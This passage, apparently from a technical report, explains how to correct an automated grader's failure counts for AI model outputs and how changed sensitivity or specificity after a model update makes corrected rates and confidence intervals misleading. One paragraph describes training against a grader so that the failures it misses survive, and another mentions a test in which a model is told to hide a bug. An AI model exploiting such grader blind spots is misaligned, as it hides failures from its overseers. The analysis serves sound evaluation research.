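Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix with entries expressed as shares of all items. It is zero when the classifier cannot tell some classes apart, so its role is similar to J's. The term ‖w‖² is large when a class that was rare in the old data has become common, because there are then few labels for an important class.

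Estimating a whole matrix takes many labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that assigned 1,000 items to six categories, from strong reject to strong accept, and gave too many middling verdicts. They estimated its matrix from 200 labelled items and averaged the results over ten runs. The correction worked well for weak accepts, reducing the grader's count from 312 to 265 when the true number was 250. It barely helped with weak rejects, where the true number was 300 and the estimate went from 22 too high to 20 too low. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that the grader confuses only neighbouring ones.

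### Using scores instead of verdicts

A grader may also give each output a score, such as an estimated probability that the output is a failure. A verdict discards the difference between scores of 0.55 and 0.99, so methods that use the scores can be more precise.

The simplest of these, due to Bella and colleagues in 2010, replaces each count in the adjusted formula with an average score. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, generalise it to any numerical score, and call the result the *ratio estimator*:

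π̂ = (average score on new outputs − average on old non-failures) / (average on old failures − average on old non-failures)

If the grader's scores averaged 0.80 on the earlier model's failures, 0.10 on its non-failures and 0.1196 on the new outputs, the estimated failure rate would be (0.1196 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 2.8%. When the score can only be 0 or 1, this ratio estimator is the same as adjusted classify-and-count.

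Vaz and colleagues show that this estimator needs only *weak prior shift*, which means that the scores within each true class have the same distribution as before, even if the outputs themselves change. For a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts, this is equivalent to stable error rates. They also prove that no method based on label shift can have a worst-case squared error that shrinks faster than the larger of 1/m and 1/n, where m is the number of labelled items and n the number of unlabelled ones. Grading more outputs therefore can't make up for a shortage of labels, whichever of these methods is used.

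Their experiments used five data sets, including spam e-mails and breast cancer records, with 150 labelled items from each class and true rates from 10% to 50%. Estimates based on probabilities were more accurate than those based on verdicts in nearly every case. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time in all but one setting, where the figure was 94%.

Marco Saerens and colleagues popularised a different approach in 2002, which finds the failure rate that makes the observed outputs most likely. It starts from the old failure rate and repeats two steps:

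1. Adjust each output's failure probability to the current estimate of the failure rate, using Bayes' rule.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate of the failure rate.

If the current estimate is 2.8% and the old rate was 10%, failures are 0.28 times as common as before and non-failures 1.08 times as common. An output with an original failure probability of 50% then gets 0.28/(0.28 + 1.08), or 21%. The steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. Tasche proves that this method is also Fisher consistent under label shift, and under a somewhat wider range of shifts. However, it needs accurate probabilities for the old data, while adjusted count needs only two error rates, which is much less.

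### How the methods perform when the assumption holds and when it fails

González and colleagues compared six methods for estimating the share of positive reviews (four or five stars) in samples of 500 Amazon reviews of books and electronics. For each test they trained a simple word-based classifier on 5,000 labelled reviews. To produce label shift, they varied the share of positive reviews from 2% to 98% in the training data and from 0% to 100% in the test samples, drawing reviews at random within each class. This gave 60,500 test samples per method.

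The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for four of the methods. Where there are two figures, one is the error for a rise of that size and the other for a fall, with the lower error first.

| Change in the share of positives | Plain count | Adjusted count | Adjusted count with probabilities | Saerens method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 points | 4.7–4.8 | 3.2–3.4 | 2.1–2.2 | 1.5–1.7 |
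| 50 points | 16.6–16.7 | 8.6–8.9 | 3.6–4.2 | 2.4–2.9 |
| 80 points | 35.5 | 8.1–8.8 | 5.8–7.7 | 3.0–4.9 |

The Saerens method was the most accurate overall, closely followed by the probability-based adjusted count and by DyS, a method that compares histograms of scores. Ordinary adjusted count was much better than plain counting for large changes, but it sometimes made very large errors. These errors occurred when one class made up only 2% of the training data, which made the classifier's error rate on that class hard to estimate. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the denominator of the formula was below 0.05. González and colleagues report that without such extreme cases, adjusted count would have performed about as well as the probability-based version or DyS. A developer whose old model rarely fails would similarly have few failures from which to estimate sensitivity.

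Both this experiment and those by Vaz and colleagues guaranteed label shift by drawing samples at random within each class. These tests measure how well the methods work with limited data, but provide no evidence that real changes are label shifts.

González and colleagues therefore also tested other kinds of shift. In one experiment, they varied the mix of book and electronics reviews. When they trained on one category and tested on the other, with half of the reviews positive in both, correcting the count increased the error. Plain counting was wrong by 7.0 or 10.7 points, depending on the direction, and adjusted count by 9.0 or 14.7. The Saerens method, which was the best under label shift, was among the worst here, with errors of 11.5 or 20.0 points. The true share of positive reviews had not changed, so no correction was needed, and the adjustment used error rates from the other category.

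A smaller change in the mix caused smaller errors. When the share of book reviews changed by 50 points and the share of positives fell from 50% to 25%, adjusted count was off by 2.2 or 3.5 points, compared with 7.0 or 9.7 for plain counting. So correcting with slightly wrong error rates can still be much better than not correcting, if the true rate has changed enough.

In another experiment, González and colleagues added or removed positive reviews in only one of the two categories, which changed the make-up of the positive class but not the negative class. The adjusting methods became less accurate, while plain counting became more accurate by luck. Plain counting tended to overestimate positives when they were scarce, but most of the remaining positives came from the category where the classifier missed more of them, and these extra misses offset part of the overestimate. All six methods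 also did worse when the researchers changed the number of stars that made a review positive. A developer who changes the definition of a failure after calibrating the grader would have the same problem.

Tasche gives an example in which the correction removes less than half of the error. He kept the calibration data from his earlier example but changed how the items in each class were distributed in the new data. The true rate was 1%. Even with no sampling error, plain counting gave 26.6% and adjusted count gave 15.8%, which would not look suspicious in itself.

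### Can a developer detect a violation without new labels?

González and colleagues conclude that there is no general and reliable way to identify which kind of shift has occurred. Some partial checks exist, such as the statistical test Vaz and colleagues propose for graders that give scores. Under weak prior shift, the distribution of scores on the new outputs must be a mixture of the old distributions for failures and non-failures. The test finds the best-fitting mixture and calculates whether the remaining mismatch is larger than chance would explain.

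The test can miss a violation, however. If the grader now gave the new model's acceptable outputs the same scores that it used to give failures, all of the new scores would match those of old failures. The fit would be perfect, and the estimated failure rate would be 100%. The test is also of little use with yes-or-no verdicts. In the running example, any flagged rate between 3% and 84% is a possible mixture, so the test would reveal a problem only if the corrected rate were below 0% or above 100%.

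Tasche suggests another check, which does work with verdicts. Under label shift, every grader should lead to the same corrected rate, whatever its error rates. If graders give clearly different corrected rates, the assumption is probably wrong. Suppose a second grader had Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.99 on the old model's outputs. If the new model really fails on 2.8% of its outputs, this grader should flag about 2.9% of them. If it flags 5% instead, its corrected rate is 5.8%, while the first grader's is still 2.8%.

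With 2,000 graded outputs and the same 400 labels, the gap of 3 points is about 1.7 standard errors if the two graders' errors are independent, so chance could explain it. Agreement between the corrected rates would not show that they are right, since the same change in the outputs may affect similar graders in the same way. A large gap would show only that at least one grader's error rates had changed. The developer would need labels for the new model's outputs to find out which corrected rate, if either, is right.

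## Why might a model update change a grader's sensitivity or specificity?

The best argument for reusing error rates is that the grader and its prompt have not changed. According to Lee and colleagues, the dataset determines how common each true label is, and the grader determines how likely each verdict is for a given true label. Updating the model under evaluation changes only the dataset, so those verdict probabilities should stay the same.

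A model update can change a grader's sensitivity even if the grader stays the same. The grader responds only to the text, not to its true label, so its chance of flagging any given text is unchanged. Sensitivity is the average of these chances over a model's failures, so it can change if the updated model fails in different ways.

### Sensitivity is an average over kinds of failure

Sort the failures into kinds, so that each failure belongs to exactly one. Let wₖ be the share of failures that are of kind k, and Seₖ the probability that the grader flags a failure of that kind. Then

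Se = w₁·Se₁ + w₂·Se₂ + … = Σ wₖ·Seₖ

The Seₖ depend on the grader and on what each kind looks like. The weights depend only on the model that wrote the outputs.

In the running example, suppose 80% of the old model's failures are blatant and 20% are subtle, and the grader catches 95% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84, the figure used so far. Suppose the update then removes 90% of the blatant failures and none of the subtle ones. Per 1,000 outputs, 8 blatant and 20 subtle failures remain, so the failure rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. The grader flags 7.6 of the blatant failures and 8 of the subtle ones, so its sensitivity falls to 15.6 / 28 ≈ 0.56.

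The same fall in the failure rate could have left sensitivity alone:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | Update removes 72% of each kind | Update removes 90% of blatant failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant failures | 80 | 22.4 | 8 |
| Subtle failures | 20 | 5.6 | 20 |
| All failures | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Failures the grader flags | 84 | 23.5 | 15.6 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The two updated models have the same true failure rate, and the grader detects each kind of failure at the same rate as before. A correction that still used 0.84 would give the right failure rate for one model and too low a rate for the other.

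With only these two kinds of failure, sensitivity stays between 0.40 and 0.95 whatever the mix. An update that fixed all the subtle failures and no others would raise it to 0.95. A new kind of failure could push sensitivity outside that range, because the grader might catch every instance of it or none.

González and colleagues changed the mix of positives in the same way by adding or removing positive reviews in only one of two product categories. They call this *local covariate shift*.

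### New styles of acceptable answer

Specificity is likewise a weighted average over kinds of acceptable output. Suppose 95% of the old model's acceptable outputs are plain answers, of which the grader passes 98%. The other 5% are long replies that decline a dangerous request while discussing the danger. These replies share many words with harmful answers, and the grader passes only 78% of them. Specificity is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.78 = 0.97.

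If the updated model writes such replies more often and they make up 25% of its acceptable outputs, specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.93. If 972 of every 1,000 outputs are acceptable, the grader falsely flags about 68 of them, instead of the 29 expected from the old specificity, even though the new replies are harmless and may well be better. A model that instead learned to decline in one short sentence might never write the long replies, and specificity would rise to 0.98.

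A change of style can affect both classes at once. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Positive and negative tweets both became longer, although length doesn't determine whether a tweet is positive. If a model update similarly made both good and bad answers longer, a grader that tends to flag long answers would flag more of both, raising its sensitivity and lowering its specificity. Lee and colleagues concede that length, style and type of prompt could break their assumption in this way.

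### Does the label produce the text, or the text the label?

Label shift is natural to expect when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. If twice as many people catch the disease, each new patient should still have roughly the symptoms that earlier patients had.

*The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* (Card and Smith, 2018) draws this distinction for text. It calls a label *intrinsic* if the label precedes the text and helps to shape it. Its example is authorship, since writers' habits of style and vocabulary appear in whatever they write. An *extrinsic* label is one that readers assign in response to the text. Hate speech is closer to this case, because the category is hard to define and, at least at first, can be identified only from people's judgements.

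With extrinsic labels, it is natural to assume that a reader's judgement of a given text stays constant. If hate speech becomes more common, that is because people are writing different texts, and the new hateful texts need not resemble the earlier ones. Card and Smith therefore expect adjusted classify-and-count to fail on such labels. However, their argument shows only that there is no general reason for it to work, since each class might still contain the same mix of texts as before.

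Most AI failures have extrinsic labels: the model writes an answer, and a reviewer then judges it unacceptable. There are exceptions, such as a test in which someone instructs a model to hide a bug in its code, where the failure is decided before the answer is written. An update changes which answers the model writes, and the mix of failures stays the same only if the update removes every kind of failure at the same rate, as in the middle column of the table above. Developers usually target something more specific, such as a category of complaint or a known weakness.

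Sensitivity can therefore change after an update even if the reviewers' standard and the grader's reaction to any given text stay the same. Card and Smith's remedy is to choose a classifier whose probabilities are accurate, then average those probabilities instead of adjusting the classifier's count. With an automated grader, the same problem then affects the probabilities. If the grader cannot distinguish subtle failures from acceptable answers, it gives both the same probability, which becomes wrong when the ratio of subtle failures to acceptable answers changes.

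### Failures that survive selection

How far sensitivity moves depends on which failures an update removes. Let rₖ be the number of failures of kind k after the update, as a fraction of the number before. The new sensitivity is

Se_new = Σ wₖ·rₖ·Seₖ / Σ wₖ·rₖ

and subtracting the old sensitivity gives

Se_new − Se_old = Cov(r, Se) / r̄

where r̄ is the average of rₖ over the old failures and Cov is the covariance over the same failures, a measure of whether the kinds that survive are also the kinds the grader catches. In the example, r̄ is 0.28 and the covariance is −0.079, so sensitivity falls by 0.28. It stays the same only if, among the old failures, survival has no correlation with being easy to catch. This is a weaker requirement than removing every kind equally, but there is an obvious reason to doubt it. Conspicuous failures are the ones that users report, developers notice and graders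 flag, so they are likely to go first.

Filtering makes the correlation almost unavoidable. Suppose that the developer leaves the old model alone but adds a filter that blocks some outputs, then runs the grader on whatever gets through. Let the filter catch 84 of every 100 failures, just as the grader does. Sixteen failures remain, and the grader's sensitivity on them depends on how similar its mistakes are to the filter's:

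| Filter | Blatant failures left | Subtle failures left | Grader's sensitivity on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 84% of each kind, and its misses are unrelated to the grader's | 12.8 | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| Catches 95% of blatant and 40% of subtle failures, with misses unrelated to the grader's within each kind | 4 | 12 | 0.54 |
| The grader itself, giving the same verdicts again | 4 | 12 | 0 |

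In the middle row, the filter and the grader both have difficulty detecting the same kind of failure. This reduces sensitivity by about a third, even though they have no idiosyncratic errors in common. In the bottom row, the grader flags nothing, although 16 of the 889 remaining outputs (1.8%) are failures. The filter has also removed every acceptable output that the grader would have flagged, so specificity rises from 0.97 to 1.

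Training can also select, less directly, for failures that a grader misses. When a developer uses an automated grader to reward a model during training, the failures that the grader flags lower the model's reward and become rarer. The failures it misses aren't penalized, and they may even become more common if answers that look good to the grader score well whether or not they are good. The remaining failures are therefore disproportionately ones that the training grader passes. If the evaluation grader makes similar mistakes, perhaps because it is a related language model with a similar prompt, its sensitivity will be lower on the trained model than on the old one.

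This reasoning gives the direction of the change but not its size, which depends largely on how hard the developer trained against the grader and how much the two graders' mistakes overlap. The direction can also reverse. If people search the outputs that the grader passed, and the developer trains the model on the failures they find, the update removes mainly subtle failures and sensitivity rises.

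### The spectrum effect in medicine

Doctors have known for decades that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change from one group of patients to another, even though medicine should favour stable error rates because diseases produce symptoms. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. One reason they gave was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make both sensitivity and specificity look higher than they are.

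This is now called the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or a companion who almost certainly is not, so the test does well. In the wider community, some of the women tested would be in the first weeks of pregnancy, and the test would be more likely to miss their pregnancies.

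Many conditions are a matter of degree, and doctors diagnose them using a cutoff, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, but a small error changes the diagnosis only for people near the cutoff. A test's error rates therefore depend on how many people are near it. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population with a single bell-shaped distribution and moved its average up and down. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each by about 30 percentage points across the range they examined.

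They then simulated a population with two separate humps, one mostly healthy and one mostly sick, so that fewer people were near the line. Sensitivity was 98% in this population and 85% in the other, and specificity was 99% and 95%. Prevalence could not have caused the differences, because 20% of people were sick in both populations.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity had a statistically significant association with the disease's prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. Within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by an estimated 0 to 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence. Sensitivity did not consistently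 rise or fall with prevalence in those data. In a later and much larger collection of 6,909 diagnostic studies, sensitivity rose with prevalence and specificity fell, as in the simulation.

These associations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways, including which patients doctors refer for testing and how reliable the final diagnosis is. They don't show how much a language model update would change a grader's error rates. But they are evidence against the assumption that makes reusing earlier error rates attractive, that sensitivity and specificity depend only on the test.

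Harmfulness and quality are also matters of degree, and the true label depends on a threshold. An update might make every output slightly safer without eliminating any kind of failure. Some of the old failures would become acceptable, and many of the rest would move closer to the threshold, where the grader is more likely to miss them. Acceptable outputs would on average be further from the threshold and draw fewer false flags. When a model improves in this way, the grader's sensitivity should fall and its specificity should rise, as they would after filtering. But a new style of harmless answer can still lower specificity, so even the direction of the total change is uncertain.

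### When stable error rates remain plausible

As in the earlier example of invented citations and arithmetic mistakes, the mix of failures does not matter if the grader catches every kind equally often. This is most likely when failure is defined narrowly and varies little in degree, such as replying in the wrong language or deleting a file the user asked to keep. It is less likely for a definition like "gives unsafe advice", which covers far more varied cases.

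A very accurate grader has a similar advantage. If it catches between 97% and 99% of every kind of failure, a change in the mix of failures can't move its sensitivity by more than two points. But even a change that small in specificity matters when failures are rare.

Sensitivity and specificity can also plausibly stay the same when the model is unchanged and only the mix of prompts shifts, provided that failures and correct answers are each as easy to grade as before. Suppose that a service starts to receive more medical questions, on which its model fails more often. Both error rates will stay the same if the grader catches wrong medical answers as often as other wrong answers and falsely flags correct medical answers as often as other correct ones. If it falsely flags correct medical answers more often, specificity will fall even though the model has not changed.

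Where the overall rates are not stable, they may still be stable within *strata*, which are groups of similar outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, for example, correcting the flagged rate within each group and then combining the results. With aₛ for the share of the new outputs in stratum s, the combined estimate is

π̂ = Σ aₛ · (pₛ + Spₛ − 1) / (Seₛ + Spₛ − 1)

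Suppose the only long outputs are the cautionary refusals that the update made more common, and that the failure rate is 2.8% and sensitivity is 0.84 for both short and long outputs. The grader then flags 4.3% of the short outputs and 23.7% of the long ones. Correcting each group's rate with its own specificity, 0.98 for short outputs and 0.78 for long ones, gives 2.8% for both, so the change in length no longer biases the estimate.

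The method needs enough labels in every stratum, but the old model may have rarely produced answers in the stratum that has grown. Of the 300 labelled non-failures in the running example, only about 15 would be long, so the estimate of 0.78 would have a standard error of nearly 11 percentage points. The method also assumes that the grader's error rates on long answers are the same for the new model as for the old one, which is the original assumption applied within a stratum.

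Stratifying by type of failure is harder, because nobody knows whether an unlabelled output is a blatant failure, a subtle failure or not a failure. Even if the grader still catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones, its flagged rate gives one equation with two unknown failure rates. The developer would need other evidence about the new mix, or a grader that gives different verdicts for the two kinds, so that the matrix method could separate them. Recording the kind and severity of each failure in the calibration set still helps, because otherwise nobody can tell how widely the Seₖ vary. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that under STARD, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, medical researchers are already expected to describe how severe the disease was in their patients.

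All these conditions concern the new model's outputs, so a developer cannot establish them by studying the grader alone. Fiedler found large differences between two models on biology questions, but would allow reusing error rates once a developer has shown that the grader's error rates are stable across a particular set of models. Showing this requires labelled outputs from each model in the set, which offsets some of the labelling work that reuse saves, and the next update will produce a model outside the set.

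## How wrong is the corrected rate when the grader's error rates have changed?

A developer who skips that check and reuses the old Se and Sp may get the wrong failure rate even with unlimited data. Simple algebra gives the size and direction of the error.

### The error formula

Let ΔSe be the grader's sensitivity on the new model minus its sensitivity on the old one, and ΔSp the same difference in specificity. Se, Sp and J still stand for the old values, from the calibration set. The grader flags the new outputs at its new error rates, so the mixing equation becomes

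p = (Se + ΔSe)·π + (1 − Sp − ΔSp)·(1 − π)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p = (1 − Sp) + J·π + [π·ΔSe − (1 − π)·ΔSp]

The first two terms are the flagged rate the developer would expect from a model with failure rate π. The bracket is the *mismatch*, the part of the flagged rate that comes from the change in the grader's error rates. The correction subtracts 1 − Sp and divides by J, which leaves

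π̂ − π = [π·ΔSe − (1 − π)·ΔSp] / J

This is exact in large samples. Fiedler derives the same formula for a model's accuracy, with the roles of Se and Sp exchanged.

When failures are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so a change in specificity enters the estimate almost in full, and dividing by J enlarges it. At a failure rate of 2.8% and J = 0.81, a change of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points, while the same change in sensitivity moves it by only 0.035 points.

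If only sensitivity changes, the error is proportional to the true rate, because the formula reduces to π̂ = π·(1 + ΔSe/J). In the earlier example of an update that removed mostly blatant failures, sensitivity fell from 0.84 to 0.557, which makes the corrected rate 35% too low whether the true rate is 2.8% or 0.1%. The error from a change in specificity does not shrink as the true rate falls. At a true rate of 0.1%, a change of one percentage point in specificity would cause an error 12 times as large as the true rate.

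A one-point change in an error rate can greatly change the corrected rate. For the Santa Clara antibody survey, Toulis (2020) calculates in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* that lowering the test's false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the estimated infection rate by about 1.3 points, more than the survey's entire corrected rate of 1.2%. Toulis was studying uncertainty about a fixed error rate, but the arithmetic is the same for one that has changed. He adds that the assumption of constant error rates may be untenable, since patients' characteristics and testing conditions can affect the results.

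The two terms in the formula have opposite signs, so if sensitivity and specificity both fall, perhaps because the new outputs are harder to judge, their effects partly cancel. If one falls and the other rises, their effects add up. The second case occurs when the grader becomes more likely to pass any output, or when a model's outputs all become slightly safer, as in the simulated disease populations described earlier.

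The effects of the changes in sensitivity and specificity cancel exactly when ΔSp = ΔSe·π/(1 − π). At a failure rate π of 2.8%, a fall of only 0.8 points in specificity would offset the fall of 28 points in sensitivity, and the corrected rate would be right by luck. González and colleagues warn of a similar coincidence in experiments where they changed the definition of a positive review. The resulting change in how common positives were could partly offset a method's own bias, which made the method look better than it was.

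A small J magnifies any mismatch, just as it magnifies sampling error.

The formula also applies when the error rates were wrong for the flagged rate from the start. *Catching One in Five* reports a grader sensitivity of about 0.2, which is the share of defect patterns the grader caught, but correcting a flagged rate for conversation turns requires the share of defective turns it caught. The study gives this mismatch as a reason to treat its corrected figures as rough illustrations.

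### The updated model at four specificities

Suppose that the updated model fails on 2.8% of its outputs and that sensitivity has fallen to 0.557, while the developer still corrects with 0.84 and 0.97. The result depends heavily on the new specificity. Errors are in percentage points:

| New specificity | Flagged rate | Error of flagged rate | Corrected rate | Error of corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
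| 0.96 | 5.4% | +2.6 | 3.0% | +0.2 |
| 0.97 | 4.5% | +1.7 | 1.8% | −1.0 |
| 0.98 | 3.5% | +0.7 | 0.6% | −2.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | −0.3 | −0.6%, clipped to 0% | −3.4, or −2.8 after clipping |

The lower sensitivity lowers the corrected rate by 1.0 point in every row. In the top row, the extra false alarms add 1.2 points and bring the estimate close to the truth. In the bottom row, the developer would report no failures for a model that fails on 28 of every 1,000 outputs.

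With 2,000 graded outputs and the 400 calibration labels used earlier, the negative value in that row is less than half a standard error below zero, so it would not look suspicious. Edwards and colleagues list validation data that do not transfer to the study population as one cause of impossible estimates, but sampling error would easily explain this one.

### When correction does harm

In the two lower rows, the uncorrected rate is closer to the true rate than the corrected one is. The correction lowers the rate from p to π̂, which increases the error if the true rate is above the midpoint of the two. At a specificity of 0.98, the midpoint is 2.1%, which is below the true rate of 2.8%.

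To state the condition in terms of the grader's error rates, let m be the mismatch and let b be the overcount that the old error rates would produce at the new failure rate:

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − π) − (1 − Se)·π

The error of the flagged rate is b + m, and the error of the corrected rate is m/J. Leaving sampling noise aside, the correction does harm when

|m| / J > |b + m|

When b is positive, as it is for rare failures, the corrected rate is further from the truth than the flagged rate if m is below −b·J/(1 + J) or above b·J/(1 − J). In the example b is 2.5 points, so the limits are −1.1 and +10.5 points. The lower limit is closer to zero because a negative mismatch brings the inflated flagged rate down towards the truth while pushing the corrected rate below it. A positive mismatch makes both rates too high, but the correction still removes some of the excess until m reaches the upper limit.

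A fairly small change in the grader's error rates can reach the lower limit. The correction does harm if specificity rises above 0.981 while sensitivity stays at 0.84, or if sensitivity falls below about 0.45 while specificity stays at 0.97. If sensitivity is 0.557, specificity only has to rise from 0.97 to just above 0.973, a difference too small to detect with 300 labelled non-failures.

Sampling noise favours the raw rate further, because the corrected rate has the larger standard error.

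### Errors that make a model look safer

The corrected rate will be too low if the grader's sensitivity has fallen or its specificity has risen. This error is dangerous when a developer wants to claim that a model is safe. The opposite changes make the rate too high, which may delay a release or prompt an unnecessary fix but does not hide failures.

A model looks safer if the grader misses more of its failures. It also looks safer if the grader's specificity rises, even though the grader has become more accurate. The correction still subtracts 3 percentage points for false alarms, so if the grader now raises only a third as many, most of that subtraction removes real failures. If sensitivity stays at 0.84 and specificity rises to 0.99, the grader flags 3.3% of the outputs, which is close to the true failure rate of 2.8%, but the corrected rate is 0.4%.

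Filtering outputs or training a model against a similar grader tends to produce errors in this direction, so a developer can't assume that the errors average out over successive updates.

A pass-or-fail test has the same weakness. In the running example, the method of Feng and colleagues turned a tolerated failure rate of 5% into a limit of 7.05% on the flagged rate. If the new error rates are really 0.557 and 0.98, a model reaches that limit only when it fails on 9.4% of its outputs, so a model with a failure rate of 9% could pass a test meant to exclude anything above 5%.

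### Why the confidence interval gives no warning

The Lang–Reiczigel interval assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the old calibration data, so it does not widen to account for a change in those rates. Lee and colleagues did not test the effect of such a change, because their simulations used the same Se and Sp for the calibration and test data.

Take the row of the table with a specificity of 0.98, where the true failure rate is 2.8% and the corrected rate is 0.6%. If the grader flags exactly the expected share, the intervals are:

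| Graded outputs of the new model | Labelled failures and non-failures of the old model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 and 300 | 0–3.0% |
| 20,000 | 100 and 300 | 0–2.7% |
| 20,000 | 1,000 and 3,000 | 0–1.4% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 and 30,000 | 0.4–0.9% |

The first interval includes the true rate only because specificity, estimated from 300 non-failures, is so uncertain. Collecting more grader verdicts would make the estimate of the flagged rate more precise, and collecting more old labels would make the estimates of the old error rates more precise. Neither would provide information about the new error rates, so the interval would narrow around 0.6%.

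The error stays at 2.2 points while the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The same error therefore equals 1.7 standard errors in the first row, about 5 in the third and 17 in the last.

Survey researchers call this the *Big Data Paradox*. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) takes the name from a 2018 paper by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The 2026 paper found that in a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, states with larger samples had larger errors in predicting Donald Trump's vote share.

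*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes two surveys with more than 10,000 respondents each. In March 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake in US states by 16 percentage points, and the Census Household Pulse overestimated it by 9. Delphi-Facebook's confidence intervals were so narrow that they had practically no chance of including the true value. A standard confidence interval doesn't account for bias, whether it comes from who answers a survey, as it did here, or from how a grader labels.

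A bootstrap like the one in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does not account for a change in the grader's error rates, because it draws Se and Sp from around their old values. Comparing the corrected rates from different graders, as Tasche suggests, can sometimes reveal a mismatch between the old and current error rates, which no interval from a single grader can do.

### Comparing the model before and after the update

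Developers often care most about whether an update made failures rarer. If they correct both models with the same error rates, the specificity in the numerator cancels:

estimated change = (p_new − p_old) / J

If the grader's error rates haven't changed, this correction gives the right answer. In the original example, it converts a 5.83-point fall in the flagged rate into the true improvement of 7.2 points.

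If the grader's error rates have changed, the old model's corrected failure rate is still right, because the calibration labels came from that model. As Fiedler notes, the estimated change between the two models is therefore off by the full error in the new model's corrected rate. If that error is larger than the true change and has the opposite sign, the estimate shows an improvement when the new model is worse, or the reverse.

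Suppose an update raises the true failure rate from 10% to 12%, while the grader's sensitivity falls to 0.70 and its specificity rises to 0.985. The grader flags 9.7% of the new outputs, down from 11.1%. After correcting for grader error using the old error rates, the developer would report that failures had fallen by 1.7 percentage points when they had risen by 2.

The interval may make this false improvement look certain. Fiedler's variance formula for the comparison, written for two independent samples of n graded outputs, is

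Var ≈ [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (n·J²) + (p_new − p_old)²·[Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J⁴

Uncertainty about specificity, which dominated the variance of a single corrected rate, now affects the variance of the change only through J. Its term is multiplied by the squared difference in flagged rates, which is tiny when the two models' rates are close. With 20,000 graded outputs from each model and only 400 old labels, the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.5 to −0.9 points. When both models answer the same prompts, Fiedler recommends calculating the first term from the paired differences in verdicts to account for the correlation between the models.

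Dividing by the same J also never changes which model has the lower rate, so a shared correction doesn't help a developer who only wants to know which model is better. If the model with the lower flagged rate actually fails more often, the correction always makes the error in the estimated difference larger. Lee and colleagues found that correction could fix Chatbot Arena model rankings that the raw verdicts had distorted, but they calibrated the grader separately on each model's comparisons.

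Even when the sign is right, the correction improves the estimate of the change only if the true change is more than (1 + J)/(2J) times the change in flagged rates. For J = 0.81, this factor is 1.12. In the table row where specificity stays at 0.97, the flagged rate falls by 6.6 points, the corrected rate by 8.2 and the true rate by 7.2. Here the correction gives a better estimate of the new model's failure rate but a worse estimate of the improvement, because part of the grader's overcount is common to both models and cancels when the flagged rates are subtracted.

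Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare groups of patients. Edwards and colleagues correct each group with its own sensitivity and specificity, and allow shared values only when the errors are *nondifferential*, meaning they do not depend on the group or other relevant characteristics.

A large enough improvement can still be convincing. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) shows that the true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by the maximum strength of the differential error. For a grader, that strength is the larger of the ratio between its sensitivities on the two models and the ratio between its false-positive rates on them.

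In the example with a specificity of 0.98, the old model's flagged rate is 3.2 times the new model's. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both about 1.5 times as high on the old model, so its true failure rate must be at least 2.1 times the new model's. The actual ratio is 3.6. If the new model were no better than the old one, sensitivity or the false-positive rate would have to be at least 3.2 times as high on the old model.

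### Can another estimator avoid dividing by J?

Prediction-powered inference has a refinement called PPI++ that copes better with weak graders. It starts from the failure rate among the labelled outputs and adds an adjustment for the difference between the grader's verdicts on those outputs and on the rest:

estimate = labelled failure rate + λ·(flagged rate on test outputs − flagged rate on labelled outputs)

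The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance. When all the outputs come from one model and the grader is nearly useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so noise in the grader's verdicts has little effect.

Fiedler considers the case where the labelled outputs come from the old model and the test outputs from the new one. In this case, λ has to convert the difference in the two models' flagged rates into a difference in their failure rates. If the grader's error rates are stable, the difference in flagged rates is J times the difference in failure rates, so only λ = 1/J gives an unbiased answer. With this value, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example, the labelled failure rate is now 10%, and both estimators give 10% − 5.83%/0.81 = 2.8%. PPI++ therefore keeps its advantage only when the developer has labels from the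 new model. Any estimator that applies one model's calibration to another is equally vulnerable to changes in the grader's error rates.

### Fiedler's simulation

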